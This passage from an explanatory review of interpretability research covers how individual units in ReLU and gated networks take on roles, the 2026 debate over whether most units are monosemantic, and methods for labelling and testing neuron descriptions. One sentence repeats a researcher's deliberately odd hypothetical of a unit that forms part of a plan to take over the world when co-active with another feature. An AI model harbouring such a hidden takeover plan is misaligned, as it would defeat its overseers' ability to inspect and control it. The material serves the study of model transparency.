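Recent methods deal with the large number of regions differently. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) converts a network into a decision tree based on its activation patterns, with a separate linear formula for each pattern. The conversion is exact, but the number of possible patterns grows exponentially with the number of units. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) also builds on an exact description, the set of inequalities that defines each region.

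*REALM* (2026) uses activation patterns to sort inputs into "regimes" and fits a simple model to each one, giving up some exactness for simplicity. How much each model leaves out depends on how similar the network's calculations are within that regime.

*Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) explains a network's output using a chosen subset of hidden units, called a path, rather than all of them. Different paths can produce different explanations of the same output. So even for one input, there may be no single correct set of other units to treat as the context.

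Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, apply a related idea to individual units. They split a polysemantic unit into several "virtual" units, each with one meaning, by finding the circuit relevant to each feature. On this approach, a unit can have several roles, but only one in each circuit.

### Gated units and their two poles

Most current language models do not use ReLU. According to *Prox* (2026), gated units have largely replaced simpler ones, and the most common type is SwiGLU, which Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral use. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) adds DeepSeek-V2 and Kimi K2, and says the theoretical reasons gated units succeed are still poorly understood.

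A SwiGLU unit has two lists of input weights. One produces the gate and the other produces a second sum, called the up-projection. If r is the normalised vector from the residual stream, the unit's activation is

a = Swish(w_gate · r) × (w_up · r)

where Swish(z) = z/(1 + e^−z). Swish is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative. In between, it dips slightly below zero. The unit adds a times its fixed output vector, v, to the stream.

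| w_gate · r | Swish | w_up · r | Activation | Change to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.76 | 3 | 5.28 | Adds 5.28v |
| 2 | 1.76 | −3 | −5.28 | Subtracts 5.28v |
| −0.5 | −0.19 | 3 | −0.57 | Subtracts 0.57v |
| −0.5 | −0.19 | −3 | 0.57 | Adds 0.57v |

The unit therefore has a positive and a negative pole, which change the stream in opposite directions along the same vector. A single gated unit can do what took three ReLU units in the earlier example. Which pole we call positive is arbitrary, because reversing the signs of both w_up and v doesn't change the unit's behaviour.

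The polytope picture fits these units only approximately. Swish is smooth, with no sharp boundary between active and inactive, although the polytope researchers suggest that "soft" polytopes could handle such functions. The multiplication is a bigger departure because, even when the gate is fully open, the effect of changing one sum depends on the value of the other. Context therefore affects a gated unit everywhere, not only at boundaries.

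*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) plots the activations of a unit in Gemma 3 4B. Its strong activations were positive about as often as they were negative, and the gate was positive in both cases. In the models the paper examined, a unit's gate weights and up-projection weights were roughly perpendicular, so the sums computed with them can vary separately.

The two poles can have related functions. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe a unit in the language model OLMo-7B that affects the prediction of the word "when". Its gate opens if the stream does not yet indicate that "when" is the next word. If the stream contains words related to time, the unit's activation is negative and promotes "when". Otherwise, the activation is positive and suppresses it. As in the example with h and c,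 the context sets the sign of the contribution, and one rule describes both poles.

Another unit, in the model's last layer, is harder to describe. Its output vector closely matches the word "again". Gerstner and Schütze (2026) used *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting gated units, to record how often each combination of gate and up-projection signs occurred in about 20 million tokens of text. On 67.7% of tokens, the gate was positive and the up-projection negative, so the unit suppressed "again". In the strongest cases, the next word was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". On 17.3% of tokens, both were negative, so the activation was positive and the unit promoted "again". The strongest of these cases came where "again" was a plausible next word, for instance after "once".

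When both sums were positive, the unit also promoted "again", but Gerstner and Schütze found no clear pattern in the text. Two different combinations of the sums produce a positive activation, so the sign of the activation alone does not always identify the unit's role. A tool that recorded only the strongest positive and negative activations would have missed the clearest pattern, because the gate is only weakly negative in the cases that show it and the activations are small.

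A unit with two poles may have only one important role. In many of Gerstner and Schütze's case studies, a unit's strongest activation of one sign was much larger than its strongest of the other, and the larger one was often easier to interpret. Shone and Dunlap report that the unit that promotes "John" in the facts about the password cracker and the Gospel has an open gate only when its activation is negative, so in practice it uses one pole.

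Some units also seem to use both of their sums to detect the same concept. If the two lists of weights are perpendicular but each partly matches that concept, requiring both sums to be positive picks it out more precisely than either sum could alone. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking and think it may explain why perpendicular weights are so common. They acknowledge that they chose units they expected to be interpretable, all from the last few layers, so their examples don't show how common any of these behaviours are.

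### Context from other tokens

Information from the rest of the text reaches an MLP unit only through attention. For each token, an attention head assigns weights to the tokens it can read from. It then multiplies each of those tokens' vectors by a fixed matrix, takes the weighted average and adds the result to the current token's vector.

Suppose the current word on its own gives a unit a gate sum of −1. An attention head places a weight of 0.75 on an earlier word whose transformed vector would contribute 4 to the gate sum, and the rest on words that contribute nothing. Ignoring normalisation, the gate sum is then −1 + 0.75 × 4 = 2. If the earlier word were replaced by one that also contributed nothing, the sum would stay at −1. With an up-projection of 3 in both cases, the unit's activation would be 5.28 in the first text and −0.81 in the second, so the unit would push the output in opposite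 directions on the same word.

The current word can also supply the context. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* studies layers that multiply two sums without applying a function such as Swish to either. It describes a small circuit in a language model that reverses the sentiment of the predicted next word if the current word is "not". This is a clear example of context changing a sign in a trained network, although the circuit connects features extracted by a separate method, not individual units.

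In effect, the context determines how much of a unit's output vector is added, and with which sign. Shone and Dunlap call such a unit a "context-gated steering vector". A sample of texts can show the unit's usual contribution, but another text might activate it alongside a new combination of units. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, raises this worry in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. His deliberately odd example is a unit that recognises pointed objects but forms part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a representation of socks.

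## The view that most units have one main role

The three views so far accept that many units have several roles and try to explain why. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues instead in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) that most units have one main role. He attributes the appearance of several roles to poor tools, badly trained networks and a narrow idea of what counts as one thing.

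He helped establish the view he now rejects. He co-wrote *Zoom In* (2020), which made the cat-and-car unit famous, and later started a project at OpenAI that found almost no interpretable units in a language model. He calls the new essay informal and a working hypothesis. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) notes that he separates his observations from his proposed explanations and his more speculative hopes.

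### Two readings of the cat and car unit

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes the original description of a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1: "one neuron that responds to cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs". Nobody could see why a network would group these things, so the researchers concluded that the unit had several unrelated meanings.

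Units like this were a serious obstacle for the project behind *Zoom In*, which tried to reverse-engineer InceptionV1 by tracing circuits from one unit to the next. A circuit is hard to trace through a unit if no one can tell what the unit responds to. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) recounts that researchers suspected superposition caused such units.

Cammarata now thinks the unit detects V shapes. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes his account of finding this. He opened a grid of images he had seen hundreds of times and, for the first time, spent a few seconds asking what single thing they might have in common. A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and the front of a car seen at an angle also comes to a point.

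The evidence for this reading comes from the unit's responses to other images. Hindustan Times reports that it responds to pool tables but not to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds V-shaped flames and fox faces, and says that rounded shapes push the unit the other way. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* mentions the nose of a bullet train. The two readings make different predictions for some of these images:

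| Image | Reported response | Expected if the unit detects cats and cars | Expected if it detects V shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox face | Active | Perhaps, since foxes resemble cats | Yes |
| Nose of a bullet train | Active | Perhaps, since trains are vehicles | Yes |
| Corner of a pool table | Active | No | Yes |
| V-shaped flame | Active | No | Yes |
| Dobermann's face | Not active | No | Unclear |
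| Snail's shell | Not active | No | No |

The pool table and the flames are the best evidence for the new reading, because they have little in common with cats or cars except their shape. The Dobermann is less helpful because its head arguably narrows to a wedge too, so someone who knew only the label "V shape" might have expected a response. The cat legs in the original description could fit, since two legs can meet at an angle, but so could many other things.

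A more demanding test would be to show the unit plain V shapes on an empty background. If they activated it as strongly as cats and cars do, the shape alone would explain the response, while a much weaker activation would mean the unit also responds to something specific to cats and cars. According to Head Topics, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the unit still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they share. This is a weaker claim than saying the unit is simply a V detector.

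The unit is apparently not a special case. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Cammarata writes that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred "pose" units, each of which detects a pose that cars, dogs and other objects share. He suggests trying to describe a unit without using groups of nouns. That would rule out "cats and cars" but allow a description of a shape, such as "something that narrows to a point".

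### The car that seemed to be hidden among dogs

*Zoom In* also introduced the idea of superposition, using a circuit in which a car feature in one layer appeared to spread over units in the next layer that otherwise responded to dogs. Olah and Cammarata concluded that the network was storing the car feature in a combination of dog units, so that later units could recover it.

Such storage is useful only if a later unit detects the combination, as the x₃ unit did in the three-input example. Cammarata now reports that no later unit in InceptionV1 detects the combination of dog units that was thought to store the car. He thinks the circuit shows ordinary generalisation and composition instead. The dog units might, for instance, respond to a pose that some cars share with dogs.

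He adds that *Zoom In* showed only one such circuit and that, as far as he knows, no one has published a second. This weakens the historical case for superposition, since many researchers took the circuit as a direct observation of it. But tracing circuits is slow, so the lack of a second example is only weak evidence that no others exist. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues don't depend on the car circuit. They show that superposition can reduce a network's errors under certain conditions, whether or not InceptionV1 meets them.

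### Recursive generalization

Some units do respond to several things that no single shape or phrase describes. Cammarata proposes that these units develop through what he calls recursive generalization, in which a unit first learns one thing and then starts responding to related things, as a branch grows smaller branches.

His example is a unit in a language model that at first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself". Each step has an obvious reason, since "diy" contains "iy" and "do it yourself" means the same as "diy". But "do it yourself" does not contain "iy", so someone who saw only the first and last steps would find no connection. A can resemble B in one respect and B can resemble C in another, so A need not resemble C.

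Cammarata traces the idea to OpenAI's 2021 paper *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks*, which studies CLIP, a model that connects images with text. The paper describes a unit in CLIP that responds to a picture of a spider, an image of the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. These inputs look very different, but most people would say they are related.

Recursive generalization and superposition both produce units that respond to several things, but for different reasons. In Cammarata's description, superposition is a second principle of learning, in which a network that has run out of units stops grouping related things and starts grouping unrelated things because they don't interfere. Many other groupings would have worked almost as well, so we learn very little from which things share a unit. With recursive generalization, the grouping is informative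 because each new meaning developed from one the unit already had.

Researchers can check this by saving copies of a network during training and following a unit from one copy to the next. If units branch, a new meaning should be closely related to an existing one, whereas if units pack unrelated things together, it could be anything that seldom occurs together with the old ones. Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 architecture and followed the units he found hardest to interpret. He reports that they took on new meanings reasonably close to their existing ones, and that he has seen this pattern everywhere he has looked.

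The two processes may not be exclusive, however. A network with too few units has to merge some features, and merging related ones might often be easiest because the same input weights can partly detect both. The basic toy models of superposition could not show this because their features were independent and had no similarities. When Elhage and colleagues made pairs of features occur together often enough, their model merged each pair into one direction.

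### Retraining the image model

Cammarata's strongest evidence against superposition in InceptionV1 is an experiment on its architecture. When he and others first studied the network, they found almost no interpretable units in its last layer. He now attributes this to architectural problems that made the later layers "overflow", and says the weak tools of the time made those layers look even less coherent than they were.

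Other researchers have since developed design changes that help a network's deep layers learn better. Cammarata applied such changes to InceptionV1 while keeping the model's size and training data the same. He reports that 99–100% of the units in the last layer became easy to interpret, and that the rest of the network was broadly legible too.

If a shortage of units had caused the mixing, a network of the same size trained on the same images should have had the same shortage. The result therefore suggests that the mixing came from how the network learned. In Jermyn and colleagues' small networks, the learning rate and starting biases also changed how many units were monosemantic, while the total number of units stayed the same. Both results fit the view that mixing is often avoidable.

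The percentage is harder to assess, because it depends on someone's judgement of what is easy to interpret. The last layer is also closest to the class labels, which provide ready-made names for many of its units. That can't be the whole explanation, since the original network's last layer was just as close to the labels and was nearly unreadable.

Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. He found that units in the smaller versions covered broader concepts. For example, a smaller version might have a single unit for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate units for specific kinds. He found no size at which the network began to combine unrelated things in one unit.

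How much this counts against superposition depends on the definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues define a feature as something a sufficiently large network would give its own unit. Each specific kind of car would then be a feature, and the small network's car unit would represent several at once. For Cammarata, the same unit has one role, detecting cars. The two sides could agree on every measurement of this unit and still disagree on whether it is polysemantic. They would differ on a unit that combined cars with something like dog noses, and Cammarata reports that such units have turned out to be rare or explainable.

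### Audits of language models

Cammarata makes a similar claim about language models. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, he and his colleagues estimated how many roles each pole of a gated unit has. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata also used modern AI tools to audit an older model, GPT-2 XL.

| | GPT-2 XL, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Qwen3-32B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the researchers counted | Units | Units, in a random sample of 500 | Poles of units |
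| Criterion | Interpretable by the project's most generous measure | One main meaning | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| Share that met it | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |
| Remainder | – | – | About 7% with two related jobs; about 2–4% not yet understood |

Cammarata adds that dense models, which use all their units on every token, seem roughly similar to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some. He also reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

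The table's figures of 1.7% and 90% are not directly comparable, as thezvi warns. They come from different models, GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B, with different kinds of unit. The audit of Qwen3-32B also counted poles rather than whole units. If 90% of poles have one main job and a unit's two poles are independent, then both poles have one main job in 81% of units, and many of those units could still have two different jobs, one for each pole. Counting poles is reasonable if a unit's two signs have separate effects, but it gives a higher share with a single job than counting whole units would.

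The 1.7% and 70% figures both concern GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 units, so 1.7% is about 5,200 of them. In a random sample of 500, chance would shift a result of 70% by only about four percentage points in either direction. The gap between the figures must therefore come from changes in the tools, the judge and the criterion. The 2023 project had a language model write an explanation of each unit, then scored how well the explanation predicted the unit's activations. That is a different criterion from having one main meaning. A unit with one main meaning can score poorly because the explanation is too crude to capture that meaning, or because the meaning accounts for only part of the unit's activity.

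The results of the Qwen3-32B audit also depend on how weak an activation can be and still count. Cammarata describes a unit for the Titanic that responds weakly to stories about other voyages, and to steam engines and other technologies of that era. A unit for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. Each of these units has one role if an auditor looks only at its strongest activations, but several related roles if the weaker ones are included. When Cammarata examined small samples more closely and considered only strong activations, he put the share of units that aren't arbitrary mixtures nearer to 97%.

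Errors in the tool can push the estimate the other way. The audit reported some unrelated jobs for the Titanic unit, but Cammarata found that in many of those cases the unit was detecting that "boat" was coming next. The tool missed this because it used only the text before each activation. He says that when he looks closely, apparently unrelated jobs nearly always turn out to be something of this kind.

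He doesn't put much weight on the percentages. According to the essay, he had left out a single score, but early reviewers wanted a rough number as a reference point.

### What counts as one job

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a unit with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him, according to IBTimes UK.

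In the examples above, "the Titanic, other voyages and steam engines" is one job if the job is "things associated with the Titanic", and three if each needs its own description. The category of "one main job, often with small related offshoots" already includes units that a stricter auditor would call polysemantic. If the auditor can also choose how broadly to define "related", the percentage of units in this category may be high only because the auditor chose a broad definition.

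Cammarata replies, in effect, that the exact count matters little. He acknowledges that it depends on choices such as whether to treat closely related idioms in two languages as one thing, and argues that why things share a unit matters much more. In a passage quoted by thezvi, he recommends treating a unit with two or three meanings as one unit with a few grouped meanings that the network treats as similar. He goes further in a passage in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, calling monosemanticity "almost the wrong question". He now thinks of units as controlling what flows through the network, and asks what each one lets through and keeps out.

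An earlier forum post, *Polysemanticity is a misnomer*, makes a related argument using the English word "gate", which covers both gates for people and gates for vehicles. To someone whose language had a separate word for each, "gate" would seem to have two meanings, although both uses share an identifiable core. The example supports the idea that some polysemanticity reflects the observer's categories, but it doesn't establish how loosely related uses can be and still share a core.

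A further risk is that people will find a unifying label after the fact for almost any collection of things. Hyperdimensional illustrates Cammarata's view with an imaginary unit that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, racing bicycle parts, warships, cigarette-wrapping machines and insulin. The list looks random until one learns that Italy produces all of them. But the example also shows how easy it is to be satisfied with a label. Suppose a broad label has a 30% chance of covering any given item, independently of the others. The chance that it covers all eight is then 0.3⁸, or about 1 in 15,000. Someone who searched 15,000 such labels would expect to find about one that fits by accident.

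An observer who lacks the right concept can think a unit has several roles when it has only one. A comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a hypothetical unit that represents entropy, a physical measure of disorder. Someone who had never heard of entropy would see the unit become more active when a system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix, and would conclude that it had two roles.

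Researchers can check a label by using it to predict the unit's responses to new inputs, including inputs that should not activate it. If the imaginary unit detected Italian products, Italian shoes should activate it and Spanish ceramic tiles should not. A vague label makes the test harder to pass because it rules out few inputs.

One of Cammarata's own examples is specific enough to test this way. In a frontier language model, he found a unit that responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali text and to web addresses containing Base64, a scheme that encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. He expected this unit to be an arbitrary mixture at last. But when he decoded the addresses, he found words with "pr", and when he translated the Bengali, he got a similar result, according to the passage in thezvi.

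In Base64, "pro" becomes "cHJv", so someone reading the raw text would not see the connection. The explanation is surprising and precise, which makes it more convincing than a broad theme. But "pr" is a common pair of letters in English, and many encoded addresses would contain it by chance. To confirm the explanation, a researcher would also need to decode addresses that did not activate the unit and check that "pr" was less common in them.

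Cammarata lists five possible reasons a unit may look polysemantic: poor tools, poor explanations based on those tools, poor learning by the network, recursive generalization and superposition. He believes superposition is rare enough for researchers to ignore when they study a network, but he does not rule it out.

### Reactions to the essay

The essay drew unusual enthusiasm for a work on interpretability. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that people might remember it as a major moment in scientific history. But thezvi quotes a reader who observed that most of the celebration came from people outside interpretability, while researchers in the field described the essay as fine.

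*Media Monitor* (2026) summarises several criticisms that *MIT Technology Review* collected. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch and said it made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and thought the essay would give the public an unrealistic impression of the field. Nanda called the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture.

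These criticisms are mostly about how much follows from the claim, and they are compatible with most units having one main job. Hilton's figure, for example, is about how much of a model people can explain, not the share of units with a readable label. Cammarata himself said that some people had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of units matter was still an open question.

Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer, because its business is interpretability. The announcement *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) says that the company's latest funding round, which valued it at $1.25 billion, would help pay for the next version of its core product. This doesn't make the findings wrong, but it is a good reason for other groups to repeat the audits, especially since these rely so heavily on judgement.

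### Which activations matter

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, appeared on 10 November 2026. Cammarata is one of its five authors, all of whom work at Goodfire, so the paper is not an independent check. It studies a different model from the audits: Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each MLP layer has many groups of units and uses only some of these groups for each token.

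Tigges and colleagues test three reasons why single units could have turned out to be impossible to study. Units might rarely have identifiable roles in the network's computation, they might have extreme activations on inputs that no short description covers, or their descriptions might be too vague to predict when they activate.

The first experiment addresses the problem of weak activations, on which the audits depended heavily. As the model processed text, the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in its expert layers. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. They concluded that units have most of their influence when their activations are extreme, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

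This supports Cammarata's decision to trust strong activations more than weak ones. If weak activations have little effect on the network, a Titanic unit's weak response to steam engines may not matter much, even though it makes the unit's role look less clear.

However, an average over ordinary text can hide damage to particular skills. The paper also describes restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations, presumably those in which both of a gated unit's sums are negative. This suggests that removing weak activations had harmed reasoning more than the small rise in loss would imply. Similarly, the unit for "again" that Gerstner and Schütze studied showed its clearest pattern in weak activations with both sums negative. Strong activations are therefore a sensible place to start describing a unit, but a description based only on them may leave out something the network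 uses.

### Grouping a unit's circuits into modes

To decide how many roles a unit has, Tigges and colleagues trace its subcircuit on each input, meaning the earlier units that drove it and the later units that used its output. They then group these subcircuits into clusters called modes, each corresponding to a computational function.

A simplified example shows how this differs from comparing texts. Suppose that three earlier units, A, B and C, can activate the unit we are studying, and that we measure how much each contributes on four passages:

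| Passage | From A | From B | From C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The same earlier units drive the activation in similar proportions in the first three passages, so those passages belong to one mode and the fourth belongs to another. This grouping would hold even if all four passages were about the same subject, or if the first three seemed to have nothing in common. A full analysis would also compare how later units use the output.

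The researchers report that most units have only one mode, or have one whose effects are overwhelmingly more important than those of the others. When a unit has several important modes, there are few enough to describe. One of their examples is a unit for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

This method partly answers the objection about loose standards, because the network's own connections help determine which inputs belong together. Researchers still have to decide how similar two subcircuits must be to count as one mode. A strict threshold would split passages 1 and 2, and a loose one could merge modes that another researcher would keep apart. Inputs that share a mode also may not have a short description in words.

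The Colorado unit also shows that a unit's modes and meanings can lead to different conclusions about how many roles it has. Colorado has tornadoes, so an auditor looking only at the texts might treat the tornado response as an offshoot of the Colorado one. If different earlier units drive the two responses, the subcircuits would still show two functions. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some units are genuinely polysemantic.

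If a unit has two modes, later layers must be able to tell them apart. In the paper's two case studies of circuits that disambiguate meanings, a unit's interactions with other components distinguish its roles. In the Colorado example, a later unit could respond to tornadoes by activating only when both the Colorado unit and a storm unit are active. In the earlier examples, h₂ likewise showed which input had activated h₁. The companion paper's account therefore overlaps with the view that other active units determine a unit's role, and even with superposition, where later units must also separate the things that share a unit. Its distinguishing claim is that most units have very few modes to separate.

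### Comparing units with random directions

A low number of modes would be less impressive if almost any direction in the layer's activations had equally few. A random direction is a mixture of all the units with randomly chosen weights. If the same methods produced equally tidy modes for such mixtures, the tidiness would come from the methods or the text, not from anything special about units. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their analysis.

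If most units have one role, random directions should be harder to describe than single units. A direction that mixes 100 such units in similar proportions could respond to anything that one of them responds to, so it should have many modes and no short description. If the network instead spread its features evenly over the units, as the face-recognition network of Parde and colleagues did with identity, a unit would be no easier to describe than a random direction.

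The same comparison helps with the worry about labels found after the fact. A capable AI agent can probably write a plausible description of almost any set of texts, so the useful measure is how much better its descriptions work for units than for random directions. A better result for units would show that their axes are special, though not necessarily the best ones available.

### Predicting when a unit activates

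The last set of tests checks whether a description is useful for more than summarising the examples it was based on. AI agents ran experiments on the units and described each one in ordinary language. The researchers then gave each description to another model, the judge, which had to use it in several ways.

One task was detection, in which the judge predicted whether the unit would activate in a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text. This is good evidence that the descriptions carry real information, but random text makes the task fairly easy. Most random passages have nothing to do with Colorado, so the judge could rule them out even with a vague description of a Colorado unit. Passages about Utah or the Rocky Mountains would better test whether the description separates text that activates the unit from similar text that doesn't.

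In another task, the judge had to simulate the unit's activation on each token, in passages where the unit was strongly active. The researchers switched the unit off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then measured how much of the damage the simulated activations repaired. If L_off is the loss with the unit off, L_sim the loss with simulated activations and L_best the lowest loss that the procedure could restore, the score is

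(L_off − L_sim) / (L_off − L_best)

The simulations recovered 73% of the restorable damage. For example, if switching a unit off raises the loss on a passage to 2.010, and the best possible restoration would lower it to 2.002, a score of 73% means that the simulated activations lower it to about 2.004. This is a stricter test than detection, because the judge has to predict how strongly the unit activates and at which token, and because errors count only if they affect the rest of the network. The remaining 27% is behaviour that affects the loss but that the descriptions don't capture, even in the passages that suit them best.

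The judge also used the descriptions to write new text, some of which activated the units more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This would be hard to do with a label that fitted the original examples only by accident. But a description could do very well on this task by naming the unit's strongest trigger and leaving out a second role, for example by mentioning Colorado and omitting tornadoes.

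All of these results concern MLP units. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, describes MLP layers as already fairly sparse and tractable, but expects a transformer's residual stream and attention to need other tools.

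## Whether the inputs that activate a unit have anything in common

Superposition and accidental sharing both predict that the inputs activating a unit will often fall into unrelated groups. Cammarata's view predicts that one description will usually fit all of those inputs. The view that context sets a unit's role predicts little about whether the inputs are related, since it is mainly about how later layers use the activation.

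To compare these predictions, researchers collect inputs that activate a unit, describe what they have in common, and check whether the description predicts the unit's activation on new inputs. This check guards against descriptions that fit the original examples only by accident. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) mentions a unit that Dreyer and colleagues found in an image classifier, which responds to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground. "Things with a thin pointer" might describe all three if a beak counts, but researchers would have to test that description on new images, perhaps of knitting needles.

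### How strong an activation has to be

As with the Titanic unit, the answer depends on which activations the researcher includes. Suppose a unit activates on 1,000 passages. Its activation is 9 on the 100 passages about Colorado and 1 on the other 900, which are about various subjects.

| What the researcher measures | Share that "Colorado" accounts for |
|---|---|
| The 20 strongest activations | 100% |
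| The sum of squared activations | 90% |
| The sum of activations | 50% |
| The number of passages with any activation | 10% |

All four figures describe the same unit. Weak activations have little effect on a model's average loss, which is a reason to prefer the upper rows. But a strong but rare second role could also be missing from the top 20, and then even the first row would be misleading.

### Matching units to a list of concepts

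Before language models could write descriptions, researchers compared units with a fixed list of concepts. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled images with labels for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, most of them outlined down to the pixel. For each unit in an image network, they marked the positions with the top 0.5% of its activations and compared the marked area with each of 1,197 concepts. The score was

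IoU = (area in both) / (area in either)

where IoU stands for "intersection over union". They counted the unit as a detector for a concept if the score was above 4%. This is a low bar. If the marked area and the concept each cover 100 pixels and share 10 of them, the score is 10/190, or 5.3%, even though nine-tenths of the marked area lies outside the concept.

If a unit matched several concepts, the researchers kept only the best match, so their results could never show that a unit had two roles. The researchers also couldn't identify a role that was missing from their list of concepts, which had no category for shapes or poses. They would have labeled the cat-and-car unit "cat" or "car", or left it unlabeled, whichever reading of it is correct.

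One of their experiments still bears on the dispute. They randomly rotated the axes of a layer with 256 units, which preserves all of the layer's information, and the number of different concepts that matched an axis fell by 80%. If the low bar alone had produced the matches, the rotated axes should have matched about as many concepts as the units did. The matches in this layer therefore depended on the units' own axes.

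Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied the method to the scene classifier with the snow unit, using a longer list of 1,825 concepts. The 512 units in its last convolutional layer matched 93 concepts, including 51 kinds of object. One unit was labelled "airplane" with an IoU of only 9.0%, but on new images a simple cut-off on its activation distinguished aircraft from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The unit therefore carries information about aircraft, but the test covered only that concept, so it doesn't rule out a second trigger.

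Descriptions written by language models have since largely replaced fixed lists. They can name a concept that nobody thought to include.

### A different meaning on each dataset

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how much the description of a unit can depend on the choice of text. They ran BERT, an early language model, on 624,712 sentences from four collections and read the sentences that activated particular units most strongly. For unit 221, the top sentences from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages began with a date and recounted an event, and those from novels described someone taking an object out of a coat, pocket or briefcase. Anyone who used only one of these collections would have given the unit a clear meaning, but that meaning would have differed depending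 on the collection.

Pairs of annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or chosen at random. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the 25 units and 82% of 33 random directions, but for 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. On average, a unit had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed three causes. First, the collections occupy separate regions of BERT's activation space, so the top sentences from each collection come from different regions. Second, sentences close together in this space tend to be alike, so the ten sentences farthest along any direction may resemble each other simply because they are neighbours. Third, some annotators see patterns too readily. The most generous annotator recorded 1.6 patterns per direction, and the strictest recorded 0.56.

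Some units kept part of their meaning across different collections of sentences. The researchers sorted sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Within a single collection, this happened for 23–30% of the combinations of unit and word, compared with 1.7% by chance. It happened in all four collections for only 1.9% of combinations, but chance would produce almost none.

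In this experiment, units were no easier to describe than random directions, whereas *Network Dissection* found the opposite. This is probably because the "units" here are the 768 coordinates of BERT's final vector for a sentence, where, as in the residual stream, little pushes features to line up with the axes. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about MLP units, but its warning about datasets applies to them too. Later studies reduce the risk by using larger and more varied datasets, but they don't eliminate it.

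### Scoring a description by simulation

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*, 2023) automated the whole procedure for every unit of GPT-2 XL. First, a second language model, the explainer, receives passages with the unit's activation on each token and writes a short explanation (Atkinson and Feucht, *Automated Interpretability*, 2024). To test the explanation, GPT-4 used it to predict the unit's activations on a set of passages. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, so a score of 0.8 means that the predictions account for 0.8², or 64%, of the variation.

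OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. Only about 0.6% of the units had a score of 0.8 or more. But a low score could mean that a unit has many roles, that it has one role people have no word for, or that the explanation is bad. GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, and its scores improved when it had to think of counterexamples and revise its explanations.

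A high score is ambiguous too. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) used new sentences to test the explanations of 300 units that had scored at least 0.8. The units activated for 64% of the sentences that contained something fitting their explanations, and only 50% of the sentences that activated them contained something fitting. For example, a unit explained as "days of the week" activated for "Wednesday" in one sentence but not for "Thursday" in another, and it also activated in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

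The simulation score missed such errors because it used only ten passages, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001" but the unit responds only to 2000. The simulation will reveal the mistake only if one of the random passages mentions 2001. If one passage in 1,000 does, the chance of that is about 0.5% (1 − 0.999⁵). Among the 300 units, the simulation score barely correlated with the results on new sentences (−0.1).

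The test by Huang and colleagues has the opposite bias. It counts every activation above zero, as the bottom row of the Colorado table does, so a unit with one strong role and many faint responses would score poorly. We therefore can't tell how many sentences in the unexplained half reflect a real second role.

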